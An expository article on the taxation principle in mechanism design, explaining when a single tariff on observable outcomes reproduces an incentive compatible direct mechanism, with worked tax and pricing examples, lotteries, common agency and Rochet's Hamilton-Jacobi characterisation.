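# The Taxation Principle in Mechanism Design: When a Tariff on Observable Outcomes Can Replace a Direct Mechanism

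## Private information, hidden actions and the revelation principle

The taxation principle is a result in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. The rule-maker can ask each person for their private information and then assign them an action and a payment. Alternatively, the rule-maker can publish a single list of charges that applies to everybody and let people choose. The taxation principle states the conditions under which the two methods lead to the same behaviour.

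In economics, the principal sets the rules and the agent acts under them. The principal may be a government, an employer or a regulator, and the agent a taxpayer, an employee or a firm. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, attribute the incentive problem between them to their different aims and the agent's better information. Both are necessary, because an agent who shared the principal's aims would need no incentives, and a principal who knew everything the agent knows could write a contract that dictates the agent's every move.

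### A tax on people of unknown ability

Income tax is the classic case. A government would like to take money from people who can easily earn a lot and give it to people who cannot, but it cannot reliably tell them apart. William Vickrey set out the problem in the 1940s but could not master its mathematics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 1996). James Mirrlees solved it some 25 years later. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) remarks that the government might guess at earning power from a person's degrees, address or age, but that the natural indicator is what the person actually earns.

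In Mirrlees's model, a person of ability n who works a share y of the available time supplies labour z = ny. The government chooses a function c, and anyone who supplies labour z may consume at most c(z) after tax. Each person then picks the working time that suits them best. The function c is the same for everyone because the government can base the tax only on z. Someone of ability 2 who works a quarter of the time and someone of ability 1 who works half the time both supply 0.5, so they face the same tax. Economists still start from this restriction. In *Optimal Income Taxation*, a more recent paper on the shape of the best schedule, the tax may depend on earnings but not on productivity or labour input. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, add differences in consumer tastes to differences in earning ability, and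 ask when a government that already has a well-designed income tax should also distort the markets for particular goods.

The agent's private information is called the agent's type, written θ, and here it is ability. The agent takes an action x, here the income earned, and pays a charge t, here the tax. A negative charge is a reward, such as a benefit payment. An outcome is whatever the principal can see afterwards. Hours of work are also hidden from the government, but ability and income together determine them exactly, so income itself can be treated as the action without losing information.

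An agent of type θ who takes action x and pays t has the payoff

v(x, θ) − t,

where v(x, θ) is the worth of the action to that type, in money. Payoffs of this form are linear in money: one more dollar of tax costs every type exactly one dollar of payoff, whatever the type is doing. Mirrlees did not assume this. In that model an extra unit of consumption means less to people who already consume a lot, and part of the case for redistribution rests on that. The linear form leaves this out, and in return the analyst can compare charges across types by plain subtraction.

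Suppose, for a worked case, that there are equally many people of ability 20 and of ability 40, and that earning an income x costs a person of ability θ an effort worth x²/(2θ), with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Then v(x, θ) = x − x²/(2θ), which gives these values before tax:

| Ability | Worth of earning 20 | Worth of earning 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 |

Without taxes, the less able earn 20 and the more able earn 40. A government that could see ability might tax each able person 5 and give the money to the others, so that everybody ends up with 15 after subtracting the cost of effort. If the government sees only income, an able person can cut back to an income of 20, which is worth 15 after the cost of effort, and collect the benefit of 5. That person ends up with 20 instead of 15, so all the able cut back and nobody is left to fund the benefit.

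### Direct mechanisms

A direct mechanism consists of two functions, x(θ) and t(θ). The principal asks the agent for a type, the agent reports some θ′, true or false, and the principal assigns the action x(θ′) and the charge t(θ′). The mechanism is incentive compatible if no type gains by a false report, that is, if for every pair of types θ and θ′

v(x(θ), θ) − t(θ) ≥ v(x(θ′), θ) − t(θ′).

The inequality is weak, so a type that is indifferent between telling the truth and lying is assumed to tell the truth. Laffont and Martimort defend this convention by arguing that the principal could make the preference strict at a negligible cost. The left-hand side is the payoff type θ receives, written U(θ). A mechanism implements a plan of actions x(θ) when each type, choosing what is best for itself, takes the action planned for it.

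If agents can refuse to take part, the principal must also leave each type at least as well off as it would be outside the arrangement. With the outside payoff set at zero, this participation condition is U(θ) ≥ 0 for every θ. Taxpayers can avoid the tax schedule only by leaving the country. Mirrlees assumes that they cannot leave, but concedes that the threat of migration has a major influence on how steeply real taxes rise with income.

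In the worked case, incentive compatibility limits how much the government can redistribute. If incomes stay at 20 and 40, an able person keeps earning 40 only if 20 − t(40) ≥ 15 − t(20), so the two tax bills can differ by at most 5. With equal numbers of each type, the government can tax the able 2.5 and pay the less able 2.5, which leaves the less able with 12.5. It can do better for them by making their position less attractive to imitate. If it assigns them an income of 10, an able person who copied them would get only 8.75 before tax, so the tax bills can differ by 11.25. The less able then end up with about 13.1, even though they earn less than they would by their own choice, a loss of earnings caused by private information.

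### The revelation principle

The revelation principle is the theorem that an incentive compatible direct mechanism can bring about whatever behaviour an arbitrary set of rules brings about. A principal therefore cannot achieve more than a direct mechanism allows by bargaining, holding auctions, handing out forms, running several rounds of talks or inventing any other arrangement.

The proof for a single agent starts from any mechanism in which the agent sends a message m from some set and each message determines an action and a charge. Type θ sends its best message, m*(θ). The principal can replace this mechanism with one that asks the agent for its type and, on a report of θ′, assigns the action and charge previously attached to m*(θ′). If type θ falsely reports θ′, it gets what it would have got by sending m*(θ′) under the old mechanism. Type θ could have sent that message but found m*(θ)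 at least as good, so reporting truthfully is a best choice, and every type ends up with the same action and charge as before.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes the same idea using a trusted mediator who works out the lies people would have told and acts on them for those people. Nobody gains by lying to such a mediator, since that would amount to lying to oneself. The principle also covers hidden actions, in which case the mediator recommends an action and the agent must find it best to obey. The philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, and several groups of economists independently reached the general version by the end of that decade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences finds the "germ" of the principle in Mirrlees's earlier tax analysis.

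The revelation principle lets the analyst choose two functions subject to a set of inequalities, instead of searching through all conceivable institutions. It also means that any limit on what incentive compatible direct mechanisms can achieve applies to every other mechanism. In the worked case, no such direct mechanism can transfer more than 2.5 to each of the less able while incomes stay at 20 and 40, so no negotiation, questionnaire or auction can either.

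The proof assumes that the principal is committed to applying the announced functions after receiving the report, because an agent who expected the government to raise the tax after a report of "ability 40" would not reveal that ability. The revelation principle also does not guarantee that agents will play the intended equilibrium when there are several. With one agent, this depends on how the agent breaks ties, but the problem with many agents is a research field of its own.

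The direct mechanism describes real institutions poorly, but nobody proposed it as a description of them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the researcher should find the best direct mechanism and then translate it into a more realistic one. Real principals mostly post terms. A shop sets a price without asking how much the customer wants the goods, and a court bases a driver's fine on speed, not on the value of the driver's time. Tax authorities ask many questions about earnings, which they can check, but never about talent. Laffont and Martimort observe that the incentive compatibility inequalities do not presuppose any communication between principal and agent, which hints at why posting terms can work. The inequalities restrict what each type would choose from a set of options, and an agent can make that choice without announcing a type.

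### What a charge can depend on

Whether posted terms are enough depends on what the principal can tie them to. Something is contractible if the principal can observe it and also prove it, so that a court would enforce a payment that depends on it. Laffont and Martimort treat separately the case in which the principal and agent both know a fact but no third party can verify it. A tariff cannot depend on such a fact, just as it cannot depend on a hidden one.

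In the simplest setting, the action itself is contractible. Examples are income in the tax problem above and the quantity a supplier delivers in Laffont and Martimort's basic model, where a court can penalise any departure from the agreed amount. A direct mechanism can then set the charge for each report as a single number, because the principal can see whether the agent took the assigned action.

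Often the principal cannot see the agent's action but can contract on outcomes that depend on it. An insurer cannot watch how carefully a policyholder locks up, but it sees the burglary claims. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three actions, which cost the agent 0, 1 and 2, and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The free action always produces the worthless outcome. The action that costs 1 produces the middle and the best outcome with equal probability, and the action that costs 2 produces the best outcome five times in six and the middle one otherwise. A principal who sees the middle outcome cannot tell which of the two costly actions the agent took, only that the action that costs 1 is more likely to produce it. The principal therefore pays for outcomes. If the payments are 0,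 1 and 3, the agent expects a net 0 from the free action, 1 from the action that costs 1, and two thirds from the action that costs 2, and so chooses the action that costs 1. Holmström (2016), in *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, notes that a fixed wage would be enough if the principal could verify the action itself.

The agent in that example has no private type. When the agent has a private type as well as a hidden action, a direct mechanism must specify, for each reported type, a recommended action and a schedule of payments, one for each possible outcome. Reporting a type then amounts to choosing a schedule.

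In some settings, the traces come to light only after some event. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study a firm that has a private estimate of how dangerous its product is, investigates further at a cost, and then launches the product or drops it. If the product does damage, the regulator learns how strong the firm's evidence of safety was at launch and can impose a penalty that depends on it, up to a legal cap. If no damage occurs, the regulator sees nothing and can collect nothing. The damage is a trigger event, meaning an event without which the principal can levy no charge. Poggi and Strulovici point out that asking for a report is especially impractical here, because the firm would have to reach an agreement with the regulator before deciding whether it wanted to launch.

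A tariff is a single schedule of charges on observable outcomes that applies to every type and requires no report. If the principal publishes several schedules and the agent picks one before acting, the agent faces a menu of tariffs, and the pick serves as a report. Removing the report means merging the schedules into one. Each type can then choose any outcome at its listed price, including outcomes whose charges the principal set with other types in mind. The question is when merging the schedules leaves every type's choice unchanged.

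## The principle and its proof when the action is observed

Under the classic taxation principle, merging the schedules into one never changes what anyone does when the principal can observe and prove the action. The principle has two directions.

- From mechanism to tariff: take any incentive compatible direct mechanism, with actions x(θ) and charges t(θ). There is a tariff T, with one charge for each action, under which every type θ finds x(θ) a best choice and pays t(θ) for it.
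- From tariff to mechanism: take any tariff T under which every type has a best choice, and call that choice x(θ). The direct mechanism that answers a report of θ with the action x(θ) and the charge T(x(θ)) is incentive compatible.

Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, credit the principle to Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet. Dughmi, Han and Nisan (2014), in *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, state that a selling mechanism is truthful if and only if there is a list of allocations and prices, which they call a menu, from which each buyer always receives a favourite entry. Such a menu is a tariff when its entries are observed actions with one charge each.

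### The proof

Start with two types, θ and θ′, that have the same action x under the direct mechanism. Type θ could report θ′ and would then get x at the charge t(θ′). Incentive compatibility rules out a gain from this, so

v(x, θ) − t(θ) ≥ v(x, θ) − t(θ′).

The value of the action is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves t(θ) ≤ t(θ′). Swapping the two types gives t(θ′) ≤ t(θ), so people who take the same action pay the same charge, whatever type they reported.

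The principal can now attach the charge to the action instead of the report. For every action x that some type takes under the mechanism, let T(x) be the charge that all types taking x pay. For every other action x, let T(x) be prohibitive, meaning high enough that no type would choose x.

It remains to check that each type still picks its intended action. Suppose type θ considers some action x that carries an ordinary charge. Some type θ′ takes that action under the mechanism, so x = x(θ′) and T(x) = t(θ′). Then

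v(x, θ) − T(x) = v(x(θ′), θ) − t(θ′) ≤ v(x(θ), θ) − t(θ) = v(x(θ), θ) − T(x(θ)).

The middle inequality follows from incentive compatibility. Any other action without a prohibitive charge gives type θ an outcome it could already get by misreporting its type, and it could not gain from that misreport. The prohibitive charges rule out the remaining actions, so x(θ) is a best choice.

The converse follows from the revelation principle, with the action as the message. Under the tariff, type θ could already have chosen x(θ′) and paid T(x(θ′)), so reporting θ′ in the direct mechanism gives it no new option.

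The argument works for any number of types, whether or not they can be ordered from low to high, and the action can be a bundle of goods as well as a number. When each type takes a different action, the tariff for x is the charge to the type that takes x. In an example from Zuo (2026), *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, a buyer values a whole unit at v, between 0 and 1, and the seller can deliver any fraction a of it. In a direct mechanism, the buyer could report v, receive the fraction v and pay v²/2. Since a equals v, the matching tariff is T(a) = a²/2. A buyer facing this tariff maximises va − a²/2 by choosing a = v, so the seller can infer v from the purchase.

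### Two types and two units

Suppose a seller has two types of customer. The low type values one unit at 10 and two units at 14. The high type values one unit at 15 and two units at 24. Under the direct mechanism, a customer who reports "low" gets one unit for 10, and a customer who reports "high" gets two units for 18.

An honest low type nets 10 − 10 = 0, and would net 14 − 18 = −4 by reporting "high". An honest high type nets 24 − 18 = 6, and would net 15 − 10 = 5 by reporting "low". Neither gains from lying and neither loses by taking part. The tariff is then T(1) = 10 and T(2) = 18. Customers can also walk away, so T(0) = 0. Each customer's net payoff under the tariff is:

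| | Buy nothing | One unit for 10 | Two units for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| High type | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The low type buys one unit, though it is indifferent between that and buying nothing, and the high type buys two. The last two columns contain the same four numbers as the check for lying.

If the seller also had a third unit, and three units were worth 16 in total to the low type and 30 to the high type, the tariff would need a charge for three units as well. Any charge of 24 or more would leave both types' choices unchanged. Rochet's version of the principle covers how low such charges can be in general.

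The same customers show why a menu of tariffs adds nothing when the action is observed. Suppose the seller posts two schedules and lets each customer pick one. Schedule A charges 10 for one unit and 30 for two, and schedule B charges 16 for one and 18 for two. The low type picks A and buys one unit, and the high type picks B and buys two. If the seller merges the schedules by keeping the lower charge at each quantity, the result is the tariff above and the purchases are unchanged. Martimort and Stole make this observation for price schedules generally. Merging works because customers already know what they will buy when they pick a schedule. An agent whose action is hidden picks a schedule before knowing which outcome will occur. Merging would give that agent the lower charge at every outcome, which is a better deal than either schedule alone.

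Suppose instead that both types get one unit, the low type for 10 and the high type for 12. No tariff can reproduce this mechanism, because T(1) would have to be both 10 and 12. The same price difference means the mechanism is not incentive compatible, since the high type nets 3 by reporting honestly but would net 5 by reporting "low". The first step of the proof rules out such a mechanism because the high type can pass for low. Any difference between the two prices, however small, would have the same effect.

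Sellers can charge different people different prices for the same thing when some customers cannot pass as others. Cinemas can offer student tickets, for example, because a customer without a student card cannot report being a student. Martimort and Stole point out that Green and Laffont examined in 1986 what happens to the revelation principle when the reports available to an agent depend on the agent's type. In the cinema's case, student status is contractible, so the cinema can base its tariff on it, and the taxation principle then holds separately within each group of customers who look alike to the seller.

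### What each premise does

The proof needs a contractible action. Laffont and Martimort list costless courts and a good supply of verifiable facts among the standing assumptions of the whole theory. But x can be something other than an ordinary action. Neoh, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals*, study a programme that gives people vouchers to recruit their contacts for HIV self-testing. Each participant privately knows how likely they are to recruit one contact, two contacts and so on. A contract sets a number of vouchers and a reward for each number of successful referrals. Their proof of the principle posts every contract that the direct mechanism could have assigned, so x is a whole contract. The resulting menu can include several reward schedules for the same number of vouchers. In one of their examples, the best menu has three different one-voucher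 contracts, ranging from a guaranteed payment to one that depends entirely on success, because participants differ in how sure they are of recruiting anybody.

Under a tariff, the principal must also be able to deter choices that are not on the list, because the agent is free to choose anything. A direct mechanism avoids this problem because the agent gets only what the principal assigns. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2015), in *The Implementation Duality*, assume that a suitable payment can bring the agent's payoff to any level, which guarantees that a high enough charge exists to deter any choice. A legal cap on penalties would break that assumption. The principal often cannot or may not penalise the agent for staying away, so Dughmi and colleagues include the option of receiving nothing and paying nothing in every menu. This does no harm in the shop example, because the mechanism already left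 both types with a payoff of at least zero.

When payoffs were linear in money, the first step was simple subtraction, but it only requires that every type prefer to pay less for any given action. If type θ weakly prefers x at the charge t(θ) to the same x at t(θ′), then t(θ) cannot exceed t(θ′). Nöldeke and Samuelson work at this level of generality, so the principle also covers Mirrlees's taxpayers. The premise fails for an agent who spends somebody else's money. Two employees who book the same flight on the company account have no reason to misreport even if one fare is 300 and the other 500. That pair of charges is therefore incentive compatible, but no single fare for the flight can reproduce it.

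Ties matter because the theorem guarantees only that the intended action is *a* best choice. With equal numbers of the two customer types, the most profitable mechanism in the example sells one unit for 10 and two for 19. At those prices the low type is indifferent between one unit and none, and the high type nets 5 from either one unit or two. If both break the tie against the seller, the low type buys nothing and the high type pays 10 instead of 19. Theorists usually assume a tie-breaking rule. Dughmi and colleagues let the buyer take the higher-priced of two equally good menu entries, and Zuo has the buyer favour the seller. Neoh and colleagues remark that the assumption makes no difference when types vary so smoothly that hardly anyone is indifferent. In the example the seller can also make the preferences strict, as Laffont and Martimort suggest, by charging 9.99 and 18.98, which costs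 three cents for each pair of customers.

The principal has to commit to the schedule, just as it would to a direct mechanism. This commitment becomes more demanding when the two parties deal with each other repeatedly. Zuo studies a seller who meets one buyer over many rounds, where the buyer's value stays fixed and the buyer may quit at any time. The seller announces at the outset how each later menu will depend on earlier choices. The seller can earn as much from a sequence of menus, without any report, as it could by asking for the buyer's value in the first round.

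The equivalence also assumes that the agent can find the best entry in the tariff. An agent who trusts a direct mechanism only has to report truthfully, while an agent facing a tariff has to compare its entries, and Laffont and Martimort concede that consumers may struggle with complicated price schedules. They sketch models of agents who make small mistakes or who compare only neighbouring options. Such agents could behave differently under the two methods even if both offered the same actions and charges.

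The proof assumes one agent and one principal. With several agents, what one pays may depend on what the others do. In an auction of several items, according to *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016), each bidder faces a price list for bundles of items that depends only on the other bidders' valuations. Each bidder therefore still has a tariff, but the seller cannot set it until the others have reported their valuations. Dequiedt and Martimort (2006), in *Mechanism Design with Private Communication*, also consider a principal who may misstate to one agent what another reported privately. They find that ruling this out amounts to having the principal offer each agent a menu of price schedules and then choose the quantities. Hammond and Guesnerie instead assume a population so large that one tax schedule can apply to everyone.

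### Random assignments

So far each report has led to one definite action. A direct mechanism can also assign a lottery over actions, which sometimes benefits the principal. Strausz (2004), in *Deterministic versus Stochastic Mechanisms in Principal–Agent Models*, constructs a case with two equally likely types of worker. Type 1's disutility from an amount of work x is x². Type 2's is x²/2 up to x = 2 and increases by 2 for each further unit. The principal values each unit of type 1's work at 10 and each unit of type 2's at 1.

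The principal would like type 1, who finds the work harder, to do more of it. No deterministic incentive compatible mechanism can achieve this, and the best one gives both types the same contract, x = 11/4 for a wage of 121/16, about 7.56. The principal's expected payoff is also 121/16. Strausz then keeps type 1's contract but offers type 2 a wage of 119/16, about 7.44, with a coin toss between x = 2 and x = 10/3. Type 2 does not mind the risk, because each unit beyond 2 costs the same, and the expected amount of work is slightly lower than before. Type 1 keeps the old contract because its cost, x², rises steeply, which makes the risk unattractive. The principal's payoff rises to 91/12, about 7.58. A more extreme lottery, which almost always gives x = 1 and very rarely an enormous x, can bring the payoff arbitrarily close to 8.25.

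A schedule of wages for the realised x cannot reproduce the coin toss. If the principal posts 119/16 for x = 2 and for x = 10/3, and 121/16 for x = 11/4, both types choose x = 2 and the principal's payoff falls to about 3.56. Changing the wages does not help. Type 1 nets zero from the contract intended for it, so the wage for x = 2 can be at most 4, since type 1 would otherwise choose x = 2. At that wage type 2 would net 2 from x = 2 and about 4.06 from x = 11/4, so it would never choose x = 2.

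The tariff has to set a wage for the lottery itself, so it offers one wage for a definite 11/4 and another for the coin toss. The proof still holds line by line with a lottery in place of x, since two types that get the same lottery must have the same payment. The first premise now requires more, because a court has to check that the principal tossed the coin fairly. Martimort and Stole note that such randomisation may be hard to verify in practice.

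Lotteries also make the price list longer, sometimes too long to write out, even though the principle guarantees that the list exists. Dughmi and colleagues study a seller of m different items who faces one buyer, who wants only one item and values each between 1 and H. They prove that for some populations of buyers, every mechanism whose description takes fewer than 2^(m/400) bits earns at most a fraction on the order of 1/log H of the best possible revenue. Many applications don't have this problem. Strausz shows that lotteries bring no gain if payoffs are linear in money, higher types value each extra unit of x at least as much as lower types do, and the best mechanism without lotteries gives different types different actions.

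### Several principals

In common agency, several principals set terms for one agent, and none of them controls what the others offer. For example, a retailer may stock the goods of two manufacturers, or two firms may lobby the same official. Direct mechanisms are not enough in this setting, because what the agent wants from one principal depends on the other principals' terms as well as on the agent's type.

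Martimort and Stole show the problem in a game where the agent has no private information. Each of two principals controls one decision, which can be A, B or C. The entries below are the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order.

| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1: A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Principal 1: B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
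| Principal 1: C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each principal lets the agent choose between B and C. The agent chooses B from both, and everybody gets 1. Principal 2 would earn 2 by offering only A if the agent still chose B from principal 1. But the agent would switch to C with principal 1, for a payoff of 10, and principal 2 would get −1. The option to choose C therefore keeps the arrangement stable, even though the agent doesn't choose it.

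With a direct mechanism, each principal can assign only one decision to the agent's single type. If principal 1 offers only B, principal 2 gains by moving to A, so that outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The outcome in which both principals impose C is still an equilibrium. Making unassigned choices prohibitive is harmless in the proof with a single principal, but with two it can remove the threat that deterred the other principal from deviating.

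Menus still suffice, however. If a principal invites messages and responds to each with some decision or lottery, the possible responses form a set, and the principal could offer that set directly and let the agent choose from it. Martimort and Stole's delegation principle states that any equilibrium outcome of a game with messages is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which the principals offer menus. The language of the messages therefore does not matter, and a contract negotiated in English is the same as one negotiated in French if both leave the agent with the same options. Peters (1999; published in 2001 as *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*) independently reached a closely related result, and added that the equilibria found with menus can persist when the principals gain access to further mechanisms.

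The one-principal theory is still partly useful. To check whether a seller's price schedule is a best response to a rival's, an analyst can work out the most that each type of buyer could get by also trading with the rival, treat that as the buyer's payoff, and solve the problem as if there were only one seller. The rival's prices for quantities that nobody buys need careful treatment, since they can change the answer.

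Menus lack the simplicity of a direct mechanism. Pavan and Calzolari (2010), in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games*, object that the menu result gives no way to predict which entry the agent will pick or to narrow down the menus worth considering. An earlier proposal had the agent report the other principals' mechanisms along with the type, but those mechanisms may in turn depend on reports about the first principal's, and so on endlessly. Pavan and Calzolari instead have the agent report the type and the contracts chosen with the other principals, which avoids the regress and covers most of the equilibria that matter in applications. Gwenaël Piaser thinks the difficulty is often overstated, because economists have used menus for many equilibria that ordinary direct mechanisms could have described. Galperti (2012), in *Common Agency with Informed Principals*,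 finds that the menu result fails when the principals themselves hold private information.

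## Rochet: the tariff and the agent's utility determine each other

The basic proof does not determine every price in the tariff. In the shop example, nobody would buy three units whether the seller charged 24 or 24,000. This ambiguity disappears if we describe a tariff by the payoff U(θ) that it leaves to each type. Jean-Charles Rochet's *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (1985) uses U to connect the taxation principle with a family of equations from physics.

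### From the tariff to U and back

Under a tariff T, type θ's indirect utility is the best payoff it can reach:

U(θ) = max over x of [v(x, θ) − T(x)].

No action gives any type more than its U(θ), so U(θ) ≥ v(x, θ) − T(x) for every type and every action. Rearranging, T(x) ≥ v(x, θ) − U(θ). The charge for x has to satisfy this inequality for all types at once, and the lowest charge that does so is

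T*(x) = max over θ of [v(x, θ) − U(θ)].

The bracket is the most that type θ would pay to have x instead of what it already gets. T*(x) is therefore the largest such amount across all types.

If the principal replaces T with T*, the action x(θ) that type θ chose under T remains optimal for that type. Type θ's bid for x(θ) is exactly T(x(θ)), so T* cannot be lower there, and T* is never higher than T. Type θ therefore pays the same for x(θ) as before. Other actions may have become cheaper, but by the definition of T*, none of them gives any type θ more than U(θ).

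In the shop example, the low type ends up with 0 and the high type with 6. Suppose that one and a half units are worth 12.5 to the low type and 20 to the high type. The bids are then:

| Units | Low type's bid | High type's bid | T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 24 |

If the seller charged less than 14 for one and a half units, the high type would switch to them. At exactly 14 it is indifferent, so T* relies on buyers breaking ties against the quantities that nobody is supposed to buy. The seller can avoid these ties by adding a cent to those charges.

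Nöldeke and Samuelson call T* an envelope tariff. They show that each attainable U belongs to exactly one such tariff, and that these are the tariffs on which every action is a best choice for at least one type. Their result also lets us check whether a proposed U is attainable by applying both formulas and seeing if the same U comes back. Suppose the seller can supply at most three units and wants to leave the low type with 0 and the high type with 20. The lowest charges that keep the low type at 0 are 10, 12.5, 14 and 16. At those charges, the high type does best by buying three units for 16, which gives it a payoff of 14. No tariff can give it 20 without leaving the low type with more than 0.

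### Reading the action off the slope of U

When types vary continuously, U contains even more information. A type θ + h close to θ could take the action x(θ) and pay the listed charge for it. It would then get U(θ) plus whatever x(θ) is worth to it beyond what it is worth to θ, so

U(θ + h) − U(θ) ≥ v(x(θ), θ + h) − v(x(θ), θ).

The charge has dropped out because both types would pay the same for x(θ). Dividing by a small positive h bounds the slope of U from below. Dividing by a small negative h reverses the inequality and bounds the slope from above by the same number. Wherever U has a slope, it must therefore satisfy the envelope condition

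U′(θ) = v_θ(x(θ), θ),

where v_θ is the rate at which the worth of a fixed action rises with the type.

In the income tax example from the first section, earning x is worth x − x²/(2θ) to a person of ability θ. Suppose an analyst knows only that each person's payoff after tax is 0.32θ, and wants to recover what people earn and the tax schedule. The worth of a fixed income x rises with ability at the rate x²/(2θ²). Setting this rate equal to the slope of the payoff, 0.32, gives x = 0.8θ. That income is worth 0.48θ before tax, so the tax must be 0.16θ, which is 20 per cent of income.

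This works because a higher income is worth relatively more to abler people, so different incomes imply different slopes. Economists call this property single crossing. Rochet and Stole explain in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening* that, under single crossing, a plan is incentive compatible if and only if the envelope condition holds at almost every type and higher types never get less. If a seller violated the second requirement by giving less of a good to people who value it more, some U would still have the right slopes, but buyers would gain by misreporting.

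The envelope condition also determines every type's charge, up to one constant added to all of them. With only two types, the payoff has no slope in type, so the same reasoning gives only a range. In the shop, the high type's payoff must exceed the low type's by at least 5, which is how much more one unit is worth to the high type than to the low type, and by at most 10, which is the same difference for two units. If the low type's payoff is 0, the seller can therefore charge anything from 14 to 19 for two units.

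### Several characteristics and several "times"

People usually differ in more than one way. Suppose a quantity x is worth ax − bx²/2 to a buyer, where a measures how much the buyer likes the good and b how quickly the buyer tires of it, and the seller knows neither. The envelope argument applies to each parameter separately. U rises with a at the rate x, and it changes with b at the rate −x²/2. Since the same x appears in both slopes, one can eliminate it:

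∂U/∂b + ½(∂U/∂a)² = 0.

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which physicists use to describe motion. It gives a function's rate of change over time in terms of its slope in space. Here b corresponds to time and a to position. If buyers also differ in a third parameter c, which lowers the value of x by cx³/3, then U also satisfies ∂U/∂c + ⅓(∂U/∂a)³ = 0, with c as a second time variable. Each further parameter of this kind adds another equation and another time variable.

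Cardin and Viterbo (2008), in *Commuting Hamiltonians and Hamilton-Jacobi multi-time equations*, credit Rochet with starting the study of such systems. These systems are difficult because one unknown function must satisfy several equations at once. Changing b and then c must give the same U as changing c and then b, which arbitrary equations would not ensure. The equations in the example do ensure it, because each rate of change depends only on the slope in a.

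The equations express that all buyers face the same tariff. If the tariff is x²/2, buyers with b = 0 choose x = a and get a payoff of a²/2. From these payoffs alone, the equation gives U = a²/(2(1 + b)) for all other buyers. The payoffs of one group thus determine everyone else's, provided that the group's members buy, between them, every quantity that the others would want.

The buyers who choose exactly one unit lie on a straight line that includes (a, b) = (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). These three buyers get payoffs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and each pays 0.5. Lines of this kind are called characteristics, and mathematicians solve Hamilton–Jacobi equations by following them. The charge is constant along each line, which is the first step of the basic proof, that people who take the same action pay the same.

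Lions and Rochet (1986), in *Hopf formula and multitime Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, found explicit solutions by generalising Eberhard Hopf's formula. For convex starting values, Hopf's formula expresses the solution as a maximum over x. In the buyer's problem, this is the maximum of ax − bx²/2 − T(x), so the tariff determines the starting values.

Buyers may also choose several things at once, such as the attributes of a car. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, study buyers who each have a private value for every attribute. A car's worth to a buyer is the sum, over its attributes, of the buyer's value for the attribute times its amount. U must then be convex, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in the type, and the chosen attributes are its slopes. If a stronger taste for speed raises the chosen comfort at some rate, a stronger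 taste for comfort must raise the chosen speed at the same rate, because both attributes are slopes of the same function. No price list can lead buyers to choose in a way that breaks this rule.

### Rochet's test for whether payments exist

Often the principal begins with a plan of actions x(θ) and wants to know whether any charges would make people follow it. Rochet answered this question in a ten-page note, *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). The plan is implementable if and only if, for every finite cycle of types θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ that returns to θ₀, the sum of the terms

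v(x(θᵢ), θᵢ₊₁) − v(x(θᵢ), θᵢ)

is at most zero. Each term compares what an action is worth to the next type in the cycle with what it is worth to the type that takes it under the plan.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that suitable charges exist. Type θᵢ₊₁ does not gain by imitating θᵢ, so

U(θᵢ₊₁) ≥ U(θᵢ) + v(x(θᵢ), θᵢ₊₁) − v(x(θᵢ), θᵢ).

Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels every U, because each appears once on each side. This leaves zero on the left and the sum on the right.

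In the shop, the only cycle to check goes from the low type to the high type and back. Its sum is (15 − 10) + (14 − 24) = −5, so the plan satisfies the condition. If the seller wanted the low type to buy two units and the high type one, the sum would be (24 − 14) + (10 − 15) = 5, and no prices could implement that plan.

The sum is also the change in total value if each type on the cycle hands its action to the next. A plan is therefore implementable exactly when no such exchange raises total value. According to Nöldeke and Samuelson, Guillaume Carlier showed that this holds exactly when the plan solves an optimal transport problem, which is the problem of matching the elements of two sets to maximize total value.

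Checking pairs of types is not always enough. Suppose the plan gives good a to type A, good b to type B and good c to type C, and the goods are worth the following amounts:

| | Good a | Good b | Good c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Type B | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Type C | 7 | 12 | 10 |

A swap between any two of them lowers their combined value from 20 to 19. But if A gives good a to B, B gives good b to C and C gives good c to A, the total for all three rises from 30 to 36. B chooses good b over good a only if it costs at least 2 less, C chooses good c over good b only if it costs at least 2 less, and A chooses good a over good c only if it costs at least 2 less. No prices satisfy all three conditions.

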